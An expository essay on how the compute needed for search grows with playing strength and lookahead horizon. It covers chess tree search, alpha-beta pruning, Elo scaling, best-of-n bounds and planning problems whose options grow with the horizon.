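# How the compute cost of search grows with skill and with lookahead

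## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

In artificial intelligence, search means working out what would follow from each available choice before settling on one. A chess program searches by trying a move on an internal board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those. It then plays whichever first move turned out best. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) recount in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer for chess in 1950, and that Alan Turing soon afterwards wrote an algorithm that looked two moves ahead. The computers of the day could not run it, so a person carried it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second.

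Search can be used for decisions outside board games too. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) describes it as a strategy that people use instinctively, and gives a procedure that would suit almost any decision: choose some set of futures to examine, estimate how good the furthest ones are, carry those estimates back to the present, and act on the best. Search can therefore serve as a rough model of thinking in general, in which a mind proposes options, looks ahead and judges the results. The question is how much more compute (computational work, counted in operations) such a mind needs for each further gain in ability.

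Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, raised a broader version of this question in a paper called *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its announcement, *New report*, describes the issue as one of "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments". This covers how much a system gains from more thinking, and whether a system that uses those gains to make itself smarter improves faster and faster or gradually stops improving. Answering the second question requires some idea of how much one round of extra compute helps.

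### Looking ahead through a tree

According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs look ahead to positions that might arise and estimate how likely each one is to lead to a win. A small example from Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) shows how these two tasks fit together. The program has three possible moves, A, B and C. The opponent has three replies to each, and the game then ends with a score. Higher scores are better for the program and worse for the opponent.

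| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Score if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The opponent chooses the reply, so against a competent opponent A and C are worth 1 each and B is worth 2. The program plays B, even though a 6 is possible after A or C. This procedure is called minimax because it alternates between taking the maximum on the program's turns and the minimum on the opponent's.

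The futures that the program considers form a *search tree*, with one branch for each option at each step. A *ply* is one move by one player. The *lookahead horizon* is how many steps into the future a search or plan reaches, here two plies. The *branching factor* is the number of options at a step, here three. This tree therefore has nine final positions, and a third ply would give 27.

Real games have far wider trees. Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, puts the branching factor of chess at about 35. Go's tree is wider still. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, every ply offers ten moves, so looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means evaluating a million.

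A program can skip some of this work without losing accuracy. Suppose the program in the example has searched A and B and found that B guarantees a 2. The first reply it examines after C leads to a 1, so C can be worth no more than 1, whatever the other two replies lead to. The program can drop C after examining seven final positions instead of nine. Skipping positions in this way is called pruning, and the savings become very large in deep trees. The number of legal moves therefore differs from the *effective branching factor*, which is the factor by which the work grows when a program searches one step deeper. A game with 35 legal moves in a typical position can have a much smaller effective branching factor.

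Even with pruning, no program can search a chess game from the first move to every possible end. Plaat calculates that plain minimax would need some $10^{38}$ seconds at a billionth of a second per position. Programs therefore stop at some depth and use an *evaluation*, a quick estimate of how good a position is without further search. Traditional chess evaluations add up weighted features such as the pieces left on the board, their freedom to move and the safety of the king. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned its evaluation instead.

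Evaluations are usually crude. In the textbook example, the rough scores for the positions after A, B and C are 2, 7 and 1. A program that looked only one ply ahead and relied on those scores would still choose B, but it would value B at 7, when good play by the opponent limits it to 2. Looking further ahead can correct this kind of error, and a better evaluation would avoid it.

A chess program can use compute to search a deeper tree or to better evaluate the positions where the search stops, and Thompson and colleagues note that most programs try to balance the two. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, leans towards evaluation. When a program learns its evaluation, much of the computation happens before the game starts. *Training compute* is the computation used to make a model, and *test-time compute* is the computation used to run it on one problem. A comparison that counts only test-time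 compute can greatly understate the total computation behind a heavily trained program.

### Elo ratings

To ask what compute buys, one needs a measure of ability, and in games the usual one is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physics professor and chess master who devised it. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A per game is

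$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a gap of 200 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.5}$, or about 0.316, so the stronger player should score 1/1.316, or 76%. For a gap of 400 points, it is $10^{-1}$, or 0.1, so the stronger player should score 1/1.1, or 91%. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists 76% and 92%. The second figure differs slightly because the table uses a slightly different curve.

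Only the difference between two ratings matters in this formula. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2800 is not meaningfully "twice as good" as one rated 1400. The same model can also be written using ratios, by giving each player a positive number called the *Bradley-Terry strength*. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that the first beats the second. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) shows that the Elo formula is this model on a different scale. Every additional 400 points multiplies strength by ten, which is why *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that rates the creations of AI models by matching them against one another, treats a 400-point gap as odds of 10 to 1. A 200-point gap gives odds of a little over 3 to 1.

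Real results depart from the formula. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points, a few points less than the formula predicts. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites work by Oliveira and colleagues, who found that the Bradley-Terry model was a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs. A single rating per player also can't represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Ratings are still useful for tracking improvement, but a difference of 20 or 30 points between two studies of programs means little.

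### What "exponential returns" means here

People often describe search as having "exponential returns", meaning that the compute required grows exponentially, with each equal gain multiplying it by the same factor. The phrase is easy to misread because in ordinary speech it suggests the opposite, that a little more input brings much more output.

The Deep Blue team planned its hardware using a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in speed adds 200 Elo points. By that rule, a gain of 200 points takes ten times the speed, 400 points takes a hundred times, and 600 points takes a thousand times. The speed required grows exponentially with the Elo gain, so the gain grows logarithmically with speed. "Exponential cost" and "logarithmic returns" both describe this relationship, but "logarithmic returns" is the safer term.

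Logarithmic returns diminish faster than the returns economists normally assume. In a standard production function, doubling an input multiplies output by a fixed factor, perhaps 1.3. With logarithmic returns, doubling the input only adds a fixed amount to output, and that amount is a shrinking share of the total. Output can still grow steadily if the input grows exponentially. Computing power grew this way for decades as chips improved, and Thompson and colleagues argue that this is why its growth mattered so much to progress in the fields they studied.

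The compute needed can also grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the first 200 points took a tenfold increase in compute, the next 200 a twentyfold increase and the 200 after that a fortyfold increase. The full 600 points would then take 8,000 times the original compute, instead of the 1,000 times needed if each step were tenfold. Even if hardware improved exponentially, skill would rise by fewer points each year.

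All of these descriptions depend on the scale used to measure the gain. If Deep Blue's designers had measured the same results in Bradley-Terry strength, their rule of thumb would have been that ten times the speed gives about three times the strength. Multiplying speed by a fixed factor would then multiply strength by a fixed factor, as the economists' formula assumes.

Outside games the choice of scale is harder, because there is no opponent to calibrate against. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AI ability in general has logarithmic returns, measuring ability by the chance of success on tasks of varying difficulty. Its author concedes that any other measure that rises whenever this one does is formally just as valid, but defends the logarithmic scale as the simplest and most natural. A commenter replied that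 the regular curves partly reflect how people design tests, because nobody releases a test that current models already pass, and designers choose a difficulty that keeps scores from reaching the ceiling too soon. The objection has some force, since a claim of logarithmic returns means little without a stated measure of ability. Elo at least corresponds to something observable, the score between two players.

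### The two claims

The first claim is that an exponential increase in compute produces a linear increase in lookahead, and with it a linear increase in rating. This is roughly the default view among people who think about game-playing programs. Thompson and colleagues defend a wider version, in which exponentially more computing power also brings linear improvement in several practical fields.

That sentence combines two steps. The step from compute to depth is mostly a matter of counting branches, and it holds as long as the effective branching factor stays constant. The step from depth to rating has to be measured. Searching deeper generally improves decisions, as Plaat observes in the 1996 thesis, but the tenth ply may not add as many rating points as the fifth. Researchers have constructed cases in which deeper search makes decisions worse, because taking the maximum of many noisy estimates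 tends to amplify the noise. According to Plaat, this seldom happens in practice.

The second claim comes from a LessWrong contributor who posts as RussellThor. RussellThor accepts the default view for chess and Go, where the number of possibilities at each ply stays roughly constant however far ahead the program looks, but doubts that it applies to the real world. RussellThor argues that looking further ahead in the real world brings in factors that a shorter forecast could safely ignore. For example, someone forecasting a house price more than five years ahead has to consider new government policy. The number of options at each step would then increase with how far ahead one looks, and the compute needed for each further gain could rise faster than exponentially.

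RussellThor offers this as a possibility, with an example but no measurements. The conclusion also may not follow from the premise. More things can happen in ten years than in one, but a planner need not examine them all. Whether the effective branching factor grows with the number of possibilities depends on how well the planner can tell which ones matter. Even if each further step of lookahead takes more compute than the last, it might also be worth more, so the benefit might grow as fast as the compute.

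The most direct evidence comes from chess engines, because an experimenter can give a program more time or depth and have it play against itself at the original setting. This isolates the effect of search, but only on a board of fixed size. Two other kinds of evidence come closer to RussellThor's worry because the number of options changes: experiments with trained players on boards of different sizes, and counts of how many options people and programs face at successive stages of a game or plan. Weather forecasting has a lookahead horizon, measured in days, and decades of records of both computing power and accuracy. Protein prediction and oil exploration have similar records but no comparable horizon, so they can be used to test whether returns are logarithmic but reveal little about looking further ahead. Language models are the hardest case to interpret. They can use more test-time compute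 on a problem or take on longer tasks, but neither amounts to searching a tree to a known depth, and their training improves at the same time.

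## Theory: when every step offers the same number of options

Suppose that a program has $b$ options at every ply and looks $d$ plies ahead. It faces $b$ positions after one ply, $b \times b$ after two, and $b^d$ at the end. Programmers call these final positions the leaves of the tree. The leaves account for nearly all the work: with 35 options per ply, about 34 of every 35 positions in the tree are leaves. If the program can afford to examine $C$ positions, it can therefore search to roughly the depth at which $b^d = C$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

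$$d = \frac{\log C}{\log b}$$

Doubling the compute turns $\log C$ into $\log C + \log 2$, so it adds $\log 2 / \log b$ plies. That amount does not depend on $C$, so a program that examines a thousand positions gains the same extra depth from a doubling as one that examines a billion.

In chess, where $b$ is about 35, doubling the compute adds about a fifth of a ply, and a full extra ply takes 35 times the compute. Plaat's 1996 thesis considers a machine that evaluates a million positions a second and has three minutes per move, enough for 180 million positions. Five plies require about 53 million and six require about 1,838 million, so the machine can search five plies ahead. A machine ten times as fast would fall just short of completing the sixth.

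Go has about 250 options per ply, so doubling the compute adds only an eighth of a ply. In a 2007 discussion on a mailing list for Go programmers, one participant suspected that this larger branching factor would change the relationship between thinking time and strength. Nick (2007) replied with essentially the derivation above, which shows that depth rises linearly with the logarithm of compute for any branching factor. A larger branching factor only reduces the slope. One line of the post multiplies two logarithms that it should add, but the conclusion is right.

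### How alpha-beta skips branches

Chess programmers have pruned their searches with a method called alpha-beta since the late 1950s. The method tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score the program has already secured with another line of play, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold it. The search abandons a position once it has shown that the position's value cannot lie between the two.

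In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, alpha rose to 1 after the search of A and to 2 after the search of B. The first reply to C then limited C to 1, which is below alpha, so the program skipped the other two replies and examined seven of the nine leaves. If the program had started with B and looked first at the opponent's best reply to A and to C, it would have examined only five. With the moves in the worst order, it would have examined all nine.

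Five is the minimum, and the reason for it explains how much pruning can save in general. To establish that the position is worth exactly 2, the program has to prove two things. One is that it can get at least 2. For this it needs only one good move of its own, B, but it must check all three replies. It must also prove that it can get no more than 2. Here it has to consider all three of its own moves, but one good reply to each is enough. In each proof, only one side's choices multiply the work, so the number of leaves grows by a factor of $b$ every second ply instead of every ply. Plaat gives the total as

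$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. The formula subtracts 1 because the two proofs share one leaf, the end of the line in which both sides play their best moves. With three options and two plies it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With ten options and six plies, it gives 1,999 leaves out of a million.

For deep trees the total is roughly $b^{d/2}$, or $(\sqrt{b})^d$. Perfect ordering therefore reduces the effective branching factor of chess from 35 to about 5.9, and the same compute allows a search twice as deep. The smallest sufficient tree for ten plies has about 105 million leaves, so the machine with 180 million positions per move can search that far ahead.

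Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025) explain in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* that every algorithm that finds the true minimax value has an effective branching factor between $\sqrt{b}$ and $b$. Earlier analyses had found that alpha-beta nearly always reaches the lower limit on random trees, but those trees gave every leaf an independent random value. In real games, a good position tends to lead to other good positions. Boige and colleagues generated trees with this property and adjustable difficulty. For games with 35 options at each step and only two outcomes, their formula gives an effective branching factor of about 6 on the easiest trees and about 19 on the hardest.

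Chess programs get close to the lower limit because they usually examine the best move first. According to Plaat, strong programs do so in more than 90% of positions. They achieve this by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and so on, storing the best move found in each position and trying it first on the next pass. The repetition adds little work. With an effective branching factor of 6, all the earlier passes together take about a fifth as much work as the last.

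### Pruning that takes risks

Modern chess engines reach an effective branching factor below $\sqrt{35}$ by accepting some risk of overlooking the best move. In a common technique called late move reductions, the engine sorts the moves by how promising they look, searches the first three or four to full depth, and searches many of the rest less deeply. If one of those turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again, usually to full depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* gives the resulting branching factor as less than 2 in many cases.

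Laskos measured the trend in *Branching Factor of top engines*, a series of forum posts from 2013 and 2014, using mostly the same 30 middlegame positions. Crafty, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, had an effective branching factor of about 4.1. AnMon, from around 1999, had 3.0, and Stockfish 3, from 2013, had 1.6. Within one engine, the factor stayed fairly steady as depth increased, as the basic rule requires. Stockfish examined an average of 5.7 million positions to reach ply 17 and 105 million to reach ply 23, and the number grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 with each ply, without a clear trend. Uski (2022), in *SF branching factor*, reported a factor of about 1.25 for a version of Stockfish with a neural-network evaluation, though only from the opening position.

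| Effective branching factor | Example | Plies gained by doubling compute | Compute needed for ten more plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Chess without pruning | 0.19 | 2.8 million billion times |
| 5.9 | Chess with perfectly ordered alpha-beta | 0.39 | 53 million times |
| 3.0 | AnMon, about 1999 | 0.63 | 59,000 times |
| 2.0 | A round figure for comparison | 1.0 | 1,024 times |
| 1.6 | Stockfish 3, 2013 | 1.5 | 110 times |

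Pruning has greatly reduced the compute needed for each further ply, but the growth is still exponential. An engine whose compute grows by a factor of 1.6 per ply needs 110 times the compute to search ten plies deeper, and the next ten plies multiply that by 110 again. The growth would stop being exponential only if the factor were 1, which would mean following a single line of play.

A participant in the forum discussion objected that programmers can easily produce low branching factors and high search depths. An engine that skips most of the tree may reach ply 20 after examining few of the possible lines. Laskos tested this by matching Komodo 8, a modern engine, against AnMon with both limited to the same depth. At depths three to nine they were within 35 Elo points of each other, even though Komodo reached depth eight after about 17,000 positions and AnMon needed 830,000. This suggests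 that Komodo's extra plies were still useful even though it searched fewer positions to reach them. It does not show that they were as useful as AnMon's, because Komodo was 288 points stronger at depth one, and whatever caused that advantage could have compensated for its more selective search at greater depths. Each match also had only 100 games, too few to detect small differences.

### From depth to rating

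Getting from depth to rating requires the separate assumption that every extra ply adds the same number of points. If that number is $k$, the rating is

$$R = R_0 + k\,d = R_0 + \frac{k}{\log b}\,\log C$$

and every doubling of compute adds $k \log 2 / \log b$ points. Nick's post makes this assumption openly and calls it "simply a way of defining playing strength". One could define strength that way, but Elo ratings come from the results of games, which need not follow the definition.

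Other assumptions about the value of each ply give very different results for the same tree. If each ply were worth half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed twice the value of the first ply, however much compute the program had. If plies became more valuable with depth, returns could be better than logarithmic. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* raises the question of when this might happen and leaves it open. With an effective branching factor of 2, each ply would have to be worth twice as much as the one before for the total gain to grow in proportion to compute.

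### What "diminishing" means on different scales

The same returns look different in Bradley-Terry strength, where 400 Elo points correspond to a factor of ten. As Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out, a rating that grows with the logarithm of some resource is therefore the same fact as a strength that grows as a power of it. If every tenfold increase in compute adds $a$ Elo points, then strength $\gamma$ follows

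$$\gamma \propto C^{\,a/400}$$

The Deep Blue team's rule of thumb, 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed, implies that strength grows as the square root of compute.

| Compute | Elo gain | Bradley-Terry strength | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 100 times | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 600 | 32 | 97% |
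| 10,000 times | 800 | 100 | 99% |

Whether these returns are diminishing depends on whether skill is measured in Elo or in Bradley-Terry strength. Strength grows more slowly than compute here, but if a doubling of compute added more than 120 Elo points, the exponent would exceed 1 and strength would grow faster than compute. The same program would then have increasing returns in Bradley-Terry strength and logarithmic returns in Elo.

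The expected score cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink to almost nothing. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that people should choose between scales according to what they value. They note that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to defeat humans does not need a larger computer. The ratio of strengths matters more to someone whose opponent also buys more compute. Under the Deep Blue rule, a program with twice its rival's compute should score about 59%, however much compute both have.

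Anyone claiming diminishing returns has to specify both the scale and whether the returns are per unit of compute or per doubling. For instance, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes charts of a language model's accuracy as showing diminishing returns because accuracy rises steadily only against the logarithm of compute. That is correct for accuracy per unit of compute, but how much each further point of accuracy is worth is a separate question.

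### The best of many proposals

Logarithmic returns can also arise without lookahead. The forum essay considers a thinker that generates $n$ independent proposals, and assumes the thinker always picks the best one. Let $X$ be the quality of one random proposal, and let $M(t)$ be the average value of $e^{tX}$ for some positive $t$. If $M(t)$ is finite, a short argument gives an upper bound on the expected quality of the best proposal.

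1. The exponential function curves upwards, so $e^{t \cdot E[\max]}$ is no larger than the average of $e^{t \max}$. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.)
2. The largest of $n$ positive numbers is no larger than their sum, so the average of $e^{t \max}$ is at most $n\,M(t)$.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$E[\max] \le \frac{\log n + \log M(t)}{t}$$

For any fixed $t$, the right-hand side grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Going from one proposal to a thousand raises this limit by as much as going from a thousand to a million.

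If quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing the best value of $t$ gives a tighter limit:

$$E[\max] \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$$

Because of the square root, the number of proposals needed grows faster than exponentially with the quality of the best one. For the best proposal to be three standard deviations above average, the thinker needs at least 90 proposals. Four standard deviations take at least 3,000, five take 270,000 and six take 66 million. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the number needed by more than the last, even though the problem has become no more complicated.

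The bound does not apply to heavy-tailed distributions. In these, extreme values are common enough that $M(t)$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the argument fails at its second step. For example, if the chance of a proposal better than $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, the best of $n$ proposals typically grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many proposals give a best one about ten times as good. If a few ideas are worth thousands of ordinary ones, generating many ideas improves the best one much more than the logarithmic bound suggests.

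The thinker must also recognise those ideas before acting on them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that when an imperfect scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, extra proposals eventually make the choice worse, because the highest score increasingly goes to a proposal that the scorer has badly overrated. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a more favourable case, in which selection can keep improving despite heavy-tailed scores because correct answers dominate the top scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tails of the scores of sampled outputs closely matched a normal distribution, which is the case where improvement takes more compute. Those scores came from automatic graders, though, and reveal little about how the value of research ideas or business plans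 varies.

Another limitation, which the forum essay acknowledges, is that the bound covers only proposals made independently, as when many computers work in parallel without communicating. It does not apply to a thinker that works in sequence, which can improve a promising proposal instead of starting again.

### Searching through combinations

The essay's other example is a search for useful combinations. With 100 possible components for each part of a design, there are 10,000 designs with two parts, a million with three, and $100^k$ with $k$ parts. The formula is the same as for the search tree, with the number of parts in place of depth. If each added part improves the best design by the same amount, the returns to search are logarithmic.

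That conclusion also assumes that good designs do not become more numerous as designs get larger. If the number of good designs also grew a hundredfold with each added part, a random search would find one just as quickly at any size. A design with eight parts has $100^8$, or ten million billion, possible versions, but if the best choice for each part did not depend on the others, 800 tests would be enough to find the best design. The number of tests grows exponentially because the parts interact, which forces the searcher to test whole designs.

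## Theory: when the number of options grows with the horizon

In RussellThor's house-price example, a forecast beyond about five years has to allow for changes such as new government policy, a new railway station nearby or in a competing suburb, and different people moving into the area.

RussellThor illustrates with small numbers how such additions increase the work. Looking two steps ahead, with two possibilities at each step, means considering 2² = 4 futures. Looking four steps ahead might mean three possibilities at each step, or 3⁴ = 81 futures, whereas two at each step would give only 2⁴ = 16. Doubling the lookahead therefore multiplies the work by about 20 instead of 4.

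The figure of 81 counts the third possibility at all four steps. If it arises only at the third and fourth steps, the total is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36. Either count could be right for a forecast of a house's price. A change of government in year six favours the lower count, because it adds no branches to year one. But a survey for a possible railway line might hardly affect the price for two years and largely determine it after ten, so someone making a ten-year forecast has to consider it from the start.

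Suppose every two further steps add one option. Ten steps then give 518,400 futures on the lower count and about 60 million on the higher one, compared with 1,024 if there are always two options. On either count, each further pair of steps multiplies the work by more than the last pair did, so the cost grows faster than exponentially.

### How fast the tree can grow

On the lower count, the number of futures after $d$ steps is

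$$N(d) = b_1 \times b_2 \times \dots \times b_d$$

where $b_i$ is the number of options at step $i$. Looking one step further multiplies the total by the number of options at the new step. How the cost grows in the long run therefore depends on whether the options keep increasing or level off.

| Options at successive steps | Futures after ten steps | Depth reachable with compute $C$ | Steps within a million futures | Steps within a trillion futures |
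|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 1,024 | $\log C / \log 2$ | 19 | 39 |
| Rising to a ceiling: 2, 3, 4, 4, … | 393,216 | about $\log C / \log 4$ | 10 | 20 |
| Rising linearly: 2, 3, 4, 5, … | 39,916,800 | about $\log C / \log\log C$ | 8 | 13 |
| Doubling: 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 36 million billion | about $\sqrt{2\log_2 C}$ | 5 | 8 |

If the number of options rises to a ceiling, the cost still grows exponentially. The early growth changes the total by a fixed factor, and after that every step multiplies the work by the same amount, as in chess. RussellThor's conclusion therefore depends on the number of options continuing to rise for as far ahead as anyone wants to look. It is not enough that a ten-year forecast involves more possibilities than a two-year one.

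When the options rise linearly, the number of futures is a factorial, so ten steps give 2 × 3 × … × 11. The depth formula in that row describes only the long-run trend. For a trillion futures, it gives about 8 steps instead of the correct 13. The number of steps gained from each millionfold increase in futures falls gradually. Ignoring rounding, going from a million futures to a trillion adds about 5.5 steps, and the next two millionfold increases add 4.8 and 4.4. Someone with noisy data covering a few of these increases could easily mistake the trend for logarithmic returns.

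In the last row, the exponents add up to give a total of $2^{1+2+\dots+d}$, or $2^{d(d+1)/2}$. Looking twice as far ahead then raises the work to roughly its fourth power. Using the higher of the two counts would give larger totals in the last three rows, but growth would still be exponential in the first two rows and faster than exponential in the last two.

Alpha-beta pruning does not change this. If the number of options rises linearly and move ordering is perfect, it reduces the 40 million final positions at ply ten to 14,234, but the number of options that survive pruning still grows with depth. More selective pruning can change it. A program that follows only the three most promising options at each step has $3^d$ futures to search, however many options there are, but it must be able to pick out those three without searching the rest.

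### Hidden information and separate agents

In formal planning, the number of possible plans can grow faster than anything in the table, even with a fixed set of options. This happens when the planner cannot see the state of the world directly and receives only a partial clue after each action. A complete plan must then specify what to do after every possible series of clues.

Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2018), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, give a formula for the number of such plans. With $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ possible observations and $d$ steps, it is

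$$|A|^{\,(|O|^d - 1)/(|O| - 1)}$$

With two actions and two observations, a three-step plan contains seven decisions: one at the start, two for the possible first observations, and four for the possible pairs of observations. Each decision can go two ways, so there are $2^7 = 128$ plans. A four-step plan contains 15 decisions, which gives 32,768 plans, and a five-step plan contains 31, which gives about two billion. Each extra step squares the number of plans and then doubles it. This growth is doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially.

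A single agent can avoid most of this work because it doesn't have to compare whole plans. Its best action after hearing a noise on the left does not depend on what it would have done after hearing one on the right. It can therefore find the best action for each history of actions and observations separately, starting with the longest histories and working backwards. In the same example, it has to evaluate only 170 sequences of actions and observations for four steps. For six steps it has to evaluate 2,730, compared with about nine billion billion plans.

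Finding the best plan for one agent therefore takes at most exponential time, according to *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013). When the agent can see the state, the time grows only polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the problem's size. These results assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. With no limit on the horizon, no algorithm can estimate the agent's best chance of eventually reaching a goal for every problem, even to within a third, according to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Estimates become possible if later rewards count for less.

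With two agents, the shortcut of solving each history separately fails. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (Aras and Dutech, 2014) describes a standard test problem in which two agents face two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other an escape route. Each agent can listen or open a door, but neither can tell the other what it has heard. Whether one agent should open a door depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has heard and on the partner's plan, so the two plans have to be chosen together.

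Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, though finding one may take much longer. No method can solve every problem of this kind in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time. With three or more agents, planning is NEXP-complete even if their combined observations would reveal the full state.

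The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. In the puzzle, tiles must cover a large square grid so that neighbouring tiles match. In the task, each agent sees one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. They can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. The squares are chosen one binary digit at a time, so 40 steps are enough to pick both from a grid of about a million squares.

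This proves that some tasks are extremely hard, but it does not show how common they are. In the tiger problem with four steps, each agent has about 14 million possible plans, so there are some 200 trillion pairs. Aras and colleagues found the best pair in 72 seconds by building plans from sequences of actions and observations, whose number grows only exponentially with the horizon. An existing method took several hours. But four steps is still a very short horizon, and all the exact methods remain doubly exponential in the worst case. According to Aras and colleagues, approximate methods seem to reach much longer horizons.

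Regularities in a problem can also reduce how much compute each added agent requires. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) consider 12 interchangeable agents, of whom eight take one action and four take another. There are 495 ways to assign the actions, but all have the same result, so a planner can treat them as one. Counting how many agents follow each plan, instead of tracking which agents follow it, removes the exponential dependence on the number of agents.

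These results show that faster-than-exponential cost can come from the need to coordinate without sharing information. They do not support RussellThor's mechanism, because the number of options at each step never grows. A house buyer making a forecast has the easier, single-agent problem and can treat other buyers, builders and ministers as part of an uncertain environment.

### Paths that lead to the same place

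The table counts paths, and many paths can lead to the same situation. Going left and then up on a grid ends on the same square as going up and then left. A walker who moves only left or up has about a million possible paths after 20 steps, but can end on only 21 squares. A planner needs to work out what to do from each square only once, however many paths lead there.

This shortcut relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the description of the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011, *Decision-Theoretic Planning*). If it holds, the planner can merge all the paths that reach the same state at the same step. The compute for each step then depends on the number of states instead of the number of paths. If only $N_0$ states can occur, total compute grows in direct proportion to the horizon.

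However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot whose world has six features: its location (five values), the tidiness of the laboratory (five values), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and one more yes-or-no fact would make 800.

In the house example, suppose that one yes-or-no factor matters in the first year, that one more becomes relevant every year, so that ten matter in year ten, and that every factor can change each year. The options then double every year, as in the last row of the table, and ten years contain 36 million billion paths. But there are only 2 states in the first year, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth, or 2,046 in all. Checking every possible change from one year's states to the next year's takes only about 700,000 calculations. Each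 further year doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of changes to check, so the amount of computation grows exponentially but no faster.

RussellThor's conclusion therefore needs a stronger premise than a steady supply of new factors. It would follow if factors arrived at an increasing rate, such as one in the first year, two more in the second, three more in the third, and so on. It could also follow if the details of the past mattered increasingly. If the effect of a housing policy depends on how long it has been in force, the state has to record the policy's age as well as its existence. A model that depends on only a limited stretch of history can still satisfy the Markov assumption by using more states. But if every detail of the past affects the future, no two paths ever merge.

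Exact repeats are also rare when quantities such as prices vary continuously, so programs often merge similar situations. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) does this for an agent that can't observe everything about its situation. It merges situations in which the agent would hold nearly the same beliefs about the world, which does little harm because small differences in belief change the value of the best plan only slightly. In some other problems, equivalent situations are easier to recognise. *RL4RLA* (2026) searches for new algorithms by adding one operation at a time, and merges partly built programs that are identical once useless code is removed. The search then grows with the number of distinct programs instead of the number of ways to write them.

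A state's value also depends on how many steps remain, just as a neglected house is worth more to an owner with eight years to repair it than to one who must sell next month. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) therefore normally keeps copies of a state separate if the program reaches them at different depths.

### Sampling futures instead of listing them

A forecaster can simulate a random sample of futures instead of listing them all. Suppose the possible house prices in ten years have a standard deviation of \$200,000. The average of 10,000 simulated prices will then typically be within about \$2,000 of the true average. This error depends on the standard deviation and the number of simulations, not on the number of possible futures. Extra factors make each simulation take a little longer, and a longer horizon usually widens the range of prices, so the same precision requires more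 simulations. If the standard deviation grows as the square root of time, as it does when yearly changes are independent, a forecast twice as far ahead needs twice as many simulations.

The simulator must include the right factors with roughly the right probabilities. If it leaves out a railway, no number of simulations will reveal the railway's effect, and 10,000 simulations will probably miss a one-in-a-million disaster. Even if the average is accurate, the actual price will typically differ from it by something like \$200,000.

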